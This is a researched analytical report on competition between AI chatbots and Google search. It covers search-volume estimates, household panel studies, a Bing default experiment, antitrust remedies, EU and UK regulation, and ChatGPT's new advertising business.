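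Eisenmann and colleagues compiled a longer list of platform attacks, in which about one attacker in ten displaced its target. That list isn't a random sample either. Many of the attackers were big companies entering a smaller one's market, which should be easier than the reverse.

The answer also depends on whether one counts challengers or leaders, because each challenger can be unlikely to win even when the leader has a substantial chance of losing. A site picked at random from the 19 search sites on Sheu and Carley's June 2000 list had a one in 19 chance of being the eventual winner, yet the leader lost. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity each had a 5% chance of displacing Google in search, and only one of them could do it, Google's chance of losing would be 25%.

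One in ten over about a decade seems a reasonable starting point for the odds that a single well-funded challenger takes an established leader's main business, though the evidence would support anything from one in twenty to one in four. OpenAI's audience raises its odds above the average challenger's, but Google has copied it faster than Nokia copied Apple, which lowers them. In a market with no incumbent, such as coding agents, the leading firm doesn't have to displace anybody, so the better starting point is Golder and Tellis's figure for early leaders, about one in two.

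## Whether people are leaving search engines for chatbots

ChatGPT's large audience threatens Google's main business only if people ask it the questions they used to type into a search engine. Estimates of ChatGPT's search volume range from under 1% to about 20% of Google's, mostly because they measure different things.

### What the published shares count

In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, written for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, the search consultant Stox derived most of that range from one set of data. He started with 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 and about 13.7 billion Google searches a day, based on Google's statement that it handles 5 trillion a year. Counting every prompt as a search puts ChatGPT at 18% of Google, but many prompts ask for things like a poem or a cover letter. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard had sorted 1.5 million conversations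 and classed only 24% as plain searches for things like facts, products and recipes. Stox thought this was too strict, because people also use Google to translate, do sums and fix code, so he put the search-like share at 65%. The last row of the table gives OpenAI's claim from November 2026.

| What the estimate counts | Source | ChatGPT as a share of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Visits sent to other websites | Stox | 0.5% |
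| Prompts that look for facts, products or recipes | Stox | 4.4% |
| All requests for information or advice | Stox | 9.4% |
| Anything people used to take to Google | Stox | 12% |
| Every prompt | Stox | 18% |
| Prompts that trigger a web search | OpenAI | about 20% |

The lowest published figures come from clicks. In July 2025 a columnist in the Independent on Saturday (2025) estimated that Google had nearly 400 times ChatGPT's usage for some news and information, which would put ChatGPT's usage at about 0.25% of Google's. Clicks are a fair measure of the traffic websites receive, but they undercount questions people ask chatbots, because someone who reads an answer in ChatGPT often has no reason to click. Peec AI, a marketing-software firm, estimated that about 40% of Google searches lead to an outside website, compared with about 5% of AI answers. On those estimates, a 0.6% share of clicks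 corresponds to nearly 5% of searches.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's search volume is a fifth of Google's came from Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that Fry gave no figure for Google's volume, no period and no region. Fry also described a search in two ways. In one quotation it is anything a person would traditionally have taken to a search engine. In another, from Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, it is any question that sends ChatGPT to the web. A request to define a word is a search under the first description even if ChatGPT answers from memory, while a request to draft a letter is a search only under the second, and only if ChatGPT looks something up on the web.

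By a rough check, the claim that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google is near the top of the plausible range. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when it was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day. With 1.2 billion users sending prompts at the same rate, it would handle about 4.3 billion. A fifth of Google's 13.7 billion searches is 2.7 billion, so nearly two-thirds of ChatGPT prompts would have to trigger a web search. MediaPost reported that the marketing-software firm Semrush found web search in 15% to 66.3% of ChatGPT sessions between late 2024 and early 2026. The analytics firm Similarweb found that only 6.8% of American ChatGPT answers cited a web source in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Some answers may use the web without linking to it, and people may send more prompts than they did in 2025. But Google's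 volume has grown too, which makes a fifth harder to reach. OpenAI can also raise ChatGPT's search count by making it check the web more often, even if nobody's habits change.

StatCounter puts Google's share at about 90%, but it counts only search engines, not chatbots such as ChatGPT. If half of all searches moved to chatbots and every search engine lost the same proportion, Google's share would still be about 90%. One publisher of AI usage figures counts 76 billion AI sessions a month in its latest report but drops the comparison with search engines as no longer reliable, according to Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

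### Following the same people over time

Researchers can't tell from a share of total volume whether people ask ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have asked Google, so they have to follow the same people before and after they start using a chatbot. Three teams have done this with data from Comscore, which records the browsing of a large panel of Americans. All three used desktop records, so they missed searches on phones.

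People often start using a chatbot when they have a lot to find out. Someone who starts looking for a job in March may start using ChatGPT and search Google heavily in the same week, then use both much less after finding work in the summer. In a simple before-and-after comparison, ChatGPT would appear to have caused the fall in searches.

The usual remedy is to compare adopters with people who will adopt later. Suppose adopters go from 35 searches a week to 25, while future adopters go from 35 to 33 over the same weeks. The estimated effect is a fall of eight searches a week, because two of the ten lost searches would probably have disappeared anyway. This comparison accounts for holidays and other events that affect everyone, and for lasting differences between people, such as a taste for new technology. It doesn't account for a job hunt that starts when someone adopts a chatbot and affects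 only that person.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, applied this method to 2,041 households that began using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023, when most chatbots couldn't search the web. They counted a household as an adopter once it had used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks. In the first three weeks, searches rose by 18 a week from an average of 33, which suggests that people do adopt at busy times, though the definition exaggerates the rise because it selects weeks when the computer was in use. Searches then returned to about their old level. From week 20 they were 7.1 a week lower, a fall of 21.7%.

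Padilla et al. argue that the chatbots caused the fall in searching, because any other cause would have had to coincide with their adoption, have no effect on searching for five months, and then reduce it.

In another check, the effect disappeared when the adoption dates were reassigned at random. The timing is good evidence against a short burst of activity as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a course or project that ended after several months. The margin of error runs from almost no fall to one of more than 40%. Searches phrased as questions fell by a third. Searches for only a website's name showed no detectable fall, though the estimate is too rough to show that they held steady.

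In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used a similar method but reached a different conclusion, suggesting that chatbots can complement search. Among 4,394 people who adopted chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024, searches rose around the time of adoption, then showed a gradual, noisy decline. Adopters also visited more websites. But the study followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, and the fall that Padilla and colleagues measured began around week 20, so the two sets of results may be compatible even though the conclusions differ.

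Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users, starting in May 2025. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included a chatbot, usually alongside a search engine. Of the switches between the two that weren't reversed within the session, 60% were from search to a chatbot. This is a modest lean towards chatbots, and the sample was small and recruited mainly through Facebook ads.

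### When ChatGPT gained web search

The fullest evidence comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026; revised November), which followed 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025. During that time, OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, first for paying subscribers, then in December 2024 for free users with accounts, and on 5 February 2025 for everyone.

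They first compared 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT with households that adopted it later. Before adopting, the first group averaged 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. These households then made about nine more searches a week in the first four weeks, six fewer in weeks 4 to 19, and 14 fewer in weeks 20 to 30, a fall of about 39%. The same households showed both the early rise that Gholami and colleagues found and the later fall that Padilla and colleagues found.

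Households that adopted ChatGPT after 5 February had web search from the start, and their searches fell sooner. In weeks 4 to 19 they made about 15 fewer searches a week, while earlier adopters barely changed. One possible explanation is that web search made ChatGPT a better substitute for Google. However, a statistical check found signs that the two groups' searches were already following different trends before adoption. The 39% figure also rests almost entirely on the 366 earlier adopters, because the records end before most of the others reach week 20. Its margin of error runs from about 13% to 65%.

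Households chose when to adopt ChatGPT, so Shi and colleagues don't claim that it caused this fall. For a cleaner test, they used the February change, whose date OpenAI chose. They compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account, and so gained web search that day, with 429 households that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. Both groups had already chosen to use an AI assistant.

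Over the next 25 weeks, the ChatGPT households used ChatGPT slightly more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change on average (the estimate was zero, give or take nearly four searches a week). But households that had made fewer than 18.5 searches a week cut them by 3.7 a week, or 35.8%. The estimate for households that had searched more was a small rise, too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

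Heavy and light searchers may have used search for different things. Heavy searchers more often ended up on social media and adult sites, while light searchers more often went to online tools and brand websites. ChatGPT can solve a maths problem, but someone who wants to watch a YouTube video still has to go to YouTube. After February, searches leading to tools fell by about 46% and those leading to brand sites by about 27%, but another reasonable estimation method gave smaller falls that could have been due to chance.

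There is reason to doubt the size of the 35.8% fall. The light searchers held only about 0.11 more ChatGPT conversations a week, or one extra every nine weeks. If those extra conversations alone replaced the missing searches, each would have replaced about 34. Web search may also have made their existing conversations more useful, but this would have to account for a lot of searches.

The average result also depends on the comparison group. An earlier draft compared households that gained web search with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude, and found a 9.4% fall in searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*. When the later draft used Gemini users as the comparison instead, the fall disappeared. Gemini users seem the better comparison, because people who use no AI assistant probably differ from ChatGPT users in many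 other ways. Some substitution is likely, especially for questions a chatbot can answer completely, but nobody has measured it well. The data also end in July 2025, when ChatGPT's audience was little more than half its present size.

### Google's growth, the overlap and Safari

Google's Sundar Pichai said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but he didn't give the rate, and Google hasn't said what counts as a query in AI Mode. If it counts each follow-up question, some of the growth comes from longer conversations rather than new tasks.

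Google also says that people who use its AI features search more. This claim has the same weakness as the studies of chatbot adopters, since people with more questions are more likely to try the features. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,100 Chrome users to different versions of Google for a week. Those whose searches all went to AI Mode had about 0.9 fewer search sessions a day than they otherwise would have, from an average of four. This doesn't refute Google's claim, because the test was short, people couldn't choose their version, and a session can contain many queries. But it does suggest that people can make more queries without using Google more often.

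Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* reports that 95% of ChatGPT users also use Google, and treats the steadiness of that figure from September 2025 to May 2026 as a sign that people are adding ChatGPT rather than replacing search with it. But a person who goes from 100 Google searches a month to one still counts as a Google user. In Shi and colleagues' data, Google's reach stayed near 49% of households throughout, even as those that adopted ChatGPT searched less. The overlap is good evidence that few people have abandoned Google, but almost no evidence of how much they use it.

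The share of Google's users who also visit ChatGPT is more informative. It was only 14.3% in August 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost All ChatGPT Users Also Use Google* (2025). If these users had searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by 39%, Google would have lost less than 6% of its queries, which growth elsewhere could easily hide. The true share is probably higher, because the figure, from Similarweb, leaves out people who use ChatGPT only through its app.

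The best-known evidence of a decline came from Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, who testified in May 2025 at the remedies hearing in the Google antitrust case. He said searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen the previous month for the first time, and attributed this to AI. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day. *The slow death of search engines* (2025) cites his statement as evidence that chatbots are taking over from search. However, Cue gave no figures, and Apple had a financial interest in the argument, because a court that thought AI was already weakening Google would have less reason to ban Google's payments to Apple.

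Google replied the same day that its total queries from Apple devices were still rising. Both statements could be correct, because an iPhone owner can also search in Google's own app or in Chrome.

These claims could all be true at once. Suppose 100 people each make 100 Google searches a month, for a total of 10,000, of which 3,000 are in Safari. A year later, 14 of them use ChatGPT and make 39% fewer Google searches. The other 86 make 20% more, partly because they ask follow-up questions in AI Mode. Google now handles 11,174 searches, nearly 12% more than before. Searches in Safari have fallen to 2,900 because some people have switched to Google's app. All 14 ChatGPT users still use Google. If each also asks ChatGPT 160 search-like questions a month, about five a day, ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google.

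If people search Google less after taking up ChatGPT, Google's total searches can't hold steady indefinitely as adoption grows. Suppose 100 people each make 100 Google searches. If half of them took up ChatGPT and cut their Google searches by 39%, the other half would have to search 39% more to keep the total at 10,000.

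## How far defaults, data and regulation protect Google

Many Google searches begin in a browser's address bar or on a phone's home screen, and go to Google because it is the default there. People who expect the incumbents to win count these defaults, and the data from Google's many searches, among its strongest complementary assets. If Google's lead rests mainly on these assets, a court could weaken it by changing the rules on defaults and data, but new rules would do much less if people simply prefer Google.

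### Paying people to use Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and three colleagues ran a field experiment in the spring of 2024. They recruited American computer users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for the next two months. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96% of them Google users.

The economists split the Google users at random into four groups. The control group only learned how to change its bookmarks. People in the second group had to choose a default search engine, then followed instructions for setting it. Those in the third could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. The fourth and largest group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which everyone in it had to choose a default again, without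 payment.

Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference in the second group, where Bing's share of searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar rise of 1.1 percentage points in an earlier version of the paper. The effect was larger among the study's few Bing users, most of whom had Bing as the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. When they had to choose, Google's share of their searches rose from about 4% to 18%.

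Payments got far more people to switch. Bing's share during the two paid weeks was 31% among those offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many people evidently don't much mind which engine they use, but a sizeable minority wouldn't give up Google for two weeks even for $25. Of those who switched, 33% kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. In the exit survey, two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

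In the two-day group, 81% took the $10. Among those who switched, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months. Of the remaining Bing users, 42% said they had stayed because they forgot to switch back or found it too much trouble, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

### Switching costs, beliefs and inattention

Allcott and his co-authors used these results to estimate a model with three frictions. The first is a switching cost, the effort of finding and changing the setting. The second is inattention, where people keep the default because they never think about it. The third is a mistaken belief about quality, since people who have never used Bing may think it is worse than they would if they tried it.

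Comparing the groups separates the effects of switching costs, experience with Bing and inattention. People who had to choose faced no switching cost, yet they behaved almost exactly like the control group, so the model's estimate of that cost is less than a cent. The two-week group differed from them only in having used Bing. At the end of the study, Bing had 22% of the two-week group's searches, against 2.5% among people who had to choose without trying it, and that gap measures what people learned. Inattention explains the result in the two-day group, where Bing's share a month after the start was about 40%, nearly double the share among people who had been asked to choose again. By the model's estimate, 34% of users never reconsider their default.

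Suppose 100 people use Chrome, where Google is the default. If all of them knew Bing well and had to choose, the model predicts that 18 would pick it. But 34 of the 100 never look at the setting, which reduces the number on Bing to about 12. Most of the other 66 have never used Bing and underrate it, which reduces the number to one. A screen that makes everybody choose raises it only to about three, because people who underrate Bing still pick Google.

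The table gives the model's estimates for desktop search in the United States, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share | Effect on the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | gain of $0.07 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | gain of $0.01 |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 50.1% | loss of $72.93 |
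| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | gain of $0.06 |
| No frictions at all | 75.8% | gain of $5.92 |

Removing all three frictions would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three-quarters of searches. (The 2025 version put Bing's share at 26%.) Making Bing the default everywhere would take much more from Google, but it would cause a large loss to users because many inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. The two-week default would avoid most of that loss. It would be awkward in practice, since someone would have to impose an unpopular search engine on everyone who bought a computer.

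The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The volunteers were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and people who answer surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer. Three of the five economists, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied Bing's search records. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. The results don't obviously favour either company, since Microsoft can point to the people who liked Bing once they tried it, and Google to the failure of choice screens and data sharing.

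ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, doesn't share Bing's main handicap, which was that few Google users had ever tried it. Inattention still works against ChatGPT, because people who like it may keep searching from the address bar out of habit. Google can also use the exposure effect, since AI Overviews introduce its AI to people who would never have downloaded the Gemini app.

### The data feedback loop

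A search engine records which results people click and how soon they come back to try another. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and settle on the third, the engine can move the third up. More users produce more records, which improve the results, which attract more users. Economists call this a data feedback loop, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives it as a reason no other search engine can match Google.

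The loop should matter most for rare searches. Any large engine gets enough searches for "weather London" to learn what people want. But if Google receives 90 searches a month for an unusual plumbing fault, a rival with a ninth of its traffic receives ten, which may be too few to learn from. At the American antitrust trial, a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases found that 93% had appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing.

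In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein, Madina Kurmangaliyeva, Jens Prüfer and Patricia Prüfer tested the first half of the loop with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. They found that its algorithm could produce results about as good as Google's when it had enough data, and that the overall difference in quality came from less popular searches. They took this as support for making large search engines share their data, because a small rival with a good algorithm could then catch up.

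Allcott and colleagues found a smaller effect. For a year, they followed 43,991 phrases that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result. Interest in a phrase can fade for reasons unrelated to the search engine, such as a news story getting old, so they counted only changes in clicking caused by changes in the ranking. Each doubling of past searches raised the click rate by a roughly constant amount. With Google's data, Bing would have about nine times as much data as it has now, a little over three doublings, and its click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

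They also tested the second half of the loop, whether better results win users. For some of the people they paid to use Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of results on each page. These people noticed the results were worse and rated Bing lower. Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero or a nine-point fall. In the model, the whole feedback loop changes the effect of any new rule by only about 1%.

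The two studies can be reconciled. Klein and his co-authors measured search quality, while Allcott's team found that modest differences in quality barely affect which engine people use. That finding may not hold for larger differences or beyond a few weeks. Google won its early users with much better results, so quality must matter when the gap is wide enough. The click estimate also comes from Bing, which already has a lot of data. If each doubling of data adds about 0.4 points, a newcomer with a thousandth of Google's data would be about ten doublings behind and could gain roughly four points from data sharing, three times as much as Bing.

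### Do language models weaken the loop?

A language model learns from ordinary text what words mean, so it can often interpret a phrase that no user has typed before. This ought to reduce the value of click records, especially for rare searches. Judge Mehta's September 2025 decision in the American case gives some support to this idea. It described a newer Google ranking model that learned from about a hundredth of the data its predecessors had used and still gave better results. But the new model's training data included users' clicks as well as paid raters' judgements.

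A model also can't provide this morning's news or a shop's current opening hours without a search system, and the Commission notes that chatbots rely on such systems for recent information. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was still years from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. He also said that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results and Google had refused.

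Chatbots also produce useful records. When a user rephrases a question, complains about a mistake or stops after the first answer, the company learns something about how good the answer was. OpenAI receives billions of prompts a day, far more than any search engine except Google has received. Language models have probably reduced the amount of user data a firm needs to enter search, but a large audience is still an advantage, which OpenAI now shares with Google.

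### Who controls the starting points

According to Mehta's 2024 ruling, about half of American searches were made on browsers and devices covered by Google's default contracts. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves, where Google needs no contract because it owns the browser, and the remaining 30% or so started elsewhere. On Edge, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches. That share is a poor measure of what people prefer, since many Edge users had never changed the setting.

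The most valuable contract is with Apple. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, and a witness at the trial put Apple's share of the search revenue at 36%. In 2020 Google estimated internally that losing this position would cost it 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones. The experiment's estimate for Chrome is somewhat lower, with Bing taking about 46% of users if it were the default. Google may have assumed the worst, or people may be less likely to change a setting on a phone.

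Google has also begun to pay for placement of its AI products. In January 2025 it started paying Samsung to install the Gemini app on its phones, a Google executive testified that April. Apple's Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT, with the user's consent, since late 2024. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would also power a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, about a twentieth of what Google pays Apple for searches. Because the model runs under Apple's name, Google gets neither the user's attention nor a place to show ads.

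OpenAI built the largest AI audience without being the default on any major phone or browser, so defaults can only partly explain which AI products people use. It is still trying to create its own starting points for users. Its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched on the Mac in October 2025 with an assistant that can read the open page and act on it. Google has shown that a new browser can overtake a built-in one. It launched Chrome in 2008 and passed Microsoft's Internet Explorer within about four years. But Google could advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the web, and Chrome was noticeably faster than Internet Explorer. Atlas uses the same underlying code as Chrome, so it has to win people over with its assistant, and Google has added Gemini to Chrome.

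In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in shares for a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. Early in 2026 OpenAI told a court that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027. A successful device would free OpenAI from Apple's and Google's terms, but the device would take years to reach as many people as either company's phones.

### The American antitrust case

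The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but ruled that it had illegally used the default contracts to keep its monopoly. His reasoning relied on the feedback loop, because the contracts denied rivals the searches they needed to improve and so left them unable to bid seriously for the defaults. He thought then that AI would not transform search soon.

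At the remedies hearing, which opened in April 2025, the government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, stop paying for defaults and share its data. CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* described the proposed penalties as sweeping. OpenAI's Turley testified that his company would be interested in buying Chrome.

Mehta refused most of this in September 2025. Google kept Chrome and its right to pay for defaults. He banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its web index and data on users' behaviour, but none of its advertising data. Google must also sell them search results for a limited time, on ordinary commercial terms. A technical committee supervises the remedies, which last six years. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year.

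AI affected the decision in two opposite ways. Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case", because investors were putting enormous sums into companies that could compete with Google, which had not happened in search for decades. He saw this as a reason to avoid drastic remedies, since the market might be changing by itself. He also feared that Google would use the same contracts to win in chatbots, so he included Gemini in the ban on exclusivity and let AI companies apply for the data.

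The judge allowed the payments because a ban would hurt Apple, phone makers and browser makers such as Mozilla, who depend on the money. A ban might also have done little for competition. If Apple had to choose a default without payment, it could well choose Google, since most of its customers seem to want it. Google would then keep the searches and save $20 billion. Allcott and colleagues model an alternative in which Microsoft buys the defaults and Google's share falls to about half. The outcome would depend on whether the ban also covered Microsoft and, if not, on how far Apple would risk annoying its customers for Microsoft's money.

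Both sides appealed in early 2026. The government asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state enforcers warned that without such a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google asked the court in October to overturn the finding, arguing that it is never illegal to win customers with a better product, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported.

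The DOJ and Google jointly asked for oral argument in the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also still disputing in Mehta's court what his order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that the enforcers wanted measures well beyond what Mehta had intended.

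A forced break-up looks unlikely. Federal agencies had lost three attempts to break up large technology companies and won none after another judge let Google keep its advertising technology business, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### European rules on data and Android

The European Union has gone further on data. Its Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms, already required Google to share search data with other engines, but almost nobody took up Google's first offer. The Commission said that offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, losing nearly every rare search made the data close to useless to rivals. Klein et al. found that data matter most for these rare searches.

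On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued detailed orders on search data and on Android. From January 2027, the first order requires Google to share queries, clicks, rankings and the pages people viewed. Providers of chatbots with a search function can apply. An outside auditor must approve each recipient's safeguards before Google shares the data. The recipient may then have the data for up to five years, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it. Google will share the data at least seven days after the search.

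The privacy rules reduce the benefit because the shared data will lack some of the rare searches that rivals most need. Google must delete names and account details, separate each query from the person's other queries, and drop queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms. It must also group the remaining records so that at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language.

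OpenAI could use the data to improve ChatGPT's search, but not to train its general models or to copy Google's results. Applicants must have offered search in the EU for two consecutive years, unless they are well-funded companies less than two years old. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in late 2024, so it has only just reached two years. It may also have to pay more than smaller applicants, because the Commission lets Google charge an extra margin when the recipient's search service is very large.

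Judging by the experiment, none of this would shift much of Google's share, at least to an established rival such as Bing. Past European rules have had small effects too. PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* cites a University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026, which found that the Act's remedies had moved about six million people to Firefox while Google kept about 90% of searches. One likely reason is that Firefox uses Google as its default search engine in most of Europe, so people can switch browsers and still search with Google.

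The Android order may matter more for AI. About 60% of EU users have an Android phone, and rival assistants can't do everything on it that Gemini can. From July 2027 people will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and let it act inside their apps, for instance to book a taxi, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Such a rival would compete for the role that Thompson expects agents to play. But the final order is less strict than the draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that rivals can use five of the features only after passing a certification scheme that Google runs.

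Google challenged both orders in court on 29 September. It objected to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026) and argued that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). It also asked the court to suspend the orders in the meantime, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), a report in The News International. A suspension could delay data sharing well beyond January.

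### ChatGPT as a search engine in law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that deals with illegal content and risks to the public. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*).

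From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a register of its ads. Google has had the same duties for years. The costs are small compared with OpenAI's spending on computing, but they begin just as it starts selling advertising in Europe.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could later name OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the status that obliges Google to share its data. OpenAI would have to meet a harder test, which includes having an entrenched position in the market. If it did, European law would limit OpenAI much as it limits Google, making it harder for OpenAI to turn a large audience into the lasting control over search that Google has had.

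### British rules

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can set rules for firms it finds to have "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025, after finding that Google handled more than 90% of British searches. In January 2026 it proposed the first rules, which would require Google to rank results fairly, show choice screens on Android phones and in Chrome, and let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary results.

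The American experiment suggests that the choice screens would shift perhaps 1% or 2% of searches. The rule for publishers could affect AI search more, because Google's written answers depend on other people's pages. If many large publishers withdrew, Google's answers would get worse, while a rival that had licensed the same articles could still use them. But most publishers may not want to lose whatever visits Google's answers still bring.

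The authority's decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review. Someone who switches from Google Search to Gemini therefore leaves the regulated service but remains a Google customer.

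## Whether AI answers can earn what search advertising earns

A company that takes queries from Google still has to make money from them. At the pace of the latest quarter, Google's "Search and other" segment earns about $253 billion a year. OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by November they were bringing in about $2 billion a year. Some of that gap exists because OpenAI's ad business is new, but selling ads beside a conversation may also be harder than selling them beside a list of links.

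### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several messages, runs an auction and places the winning ad. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that their knees hurt after running, asks what kind of shoe might help, and then adds that they can spend $120. OpenAI's system reads these messages together, whereas a system that matched keywords one message at a time would find little to advertise in response to the first.

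Advertisers have no influence on ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The ad system matches ads to the conversation using each ad's title, text and linked page. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that in some countries, the system also uses the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads, if their settings allow it.

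Most advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. If a shop will pay $30 for a sale, and the system estimates that one click in 100 will lead to a sale, a click is worth about 30 cents to the shop. Software on the shop's website reports purchases to OpenAI, which can use them to improve later estimates. The winning ad appears as a labelled card below the answer, and only people on the free version or the cheap Go subscription see it.

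*Similarweb ads in AI insights*, notes on a presentation by the analytics firm, reports that 44% of ChatGPT's ads appear in the first turn of a conversation. Each turn advertises only one brand, so OpenAI has fewer chances of a click than Google has on a page with several ads. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude.

### Ads in Google's AI answers

Google began placing ads in AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). It draws the ads from advertisers' existing campaigns, so a shop that already advertises on Google can appear in a generated answer without setting up a new campaign. An ad inside an AI Overview has to suit both the query and the answer. In AI Mode, according to the Similarweb notes, Google matches ads to the query, shows several advertisers in one response and places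 98.5% of the ads in the first turn.

Google and OpenAI sell to different advertisers. The biggest advertisers in Google's AI Mode were retailers such as eBay and Walmart, while ChatGPT's included HubSpot, which sells marketing software, and Preply, which sells language lessons. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, found the same emphasis on retail in data covering five shopping categories.

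Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that led to a ChatGPT ad would never have triggered a Google Shopping ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search*. This suggests that OpenAI can sell ads on queries Google misses, although many of them might still have triggered Google's ordinary text ads rather than its Shopping ads, which show products for sale.

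Google has said that AI Overviews, unlike AI Mode, earn about as much as ordinary search results. A likely reason is that a page with an AI Overview still has room for the usual ads, while a long conversation doesn't.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

ChatGPT's ads launched in the United States on 9 February 2026. Within six weeks, they reached a run rate of $100 million, although fewer than 20% of eligible American users were seeing them. Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* (2026) describes early advertisers' complaints that OpenAI was showing too few of their ads. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system that let small businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff.

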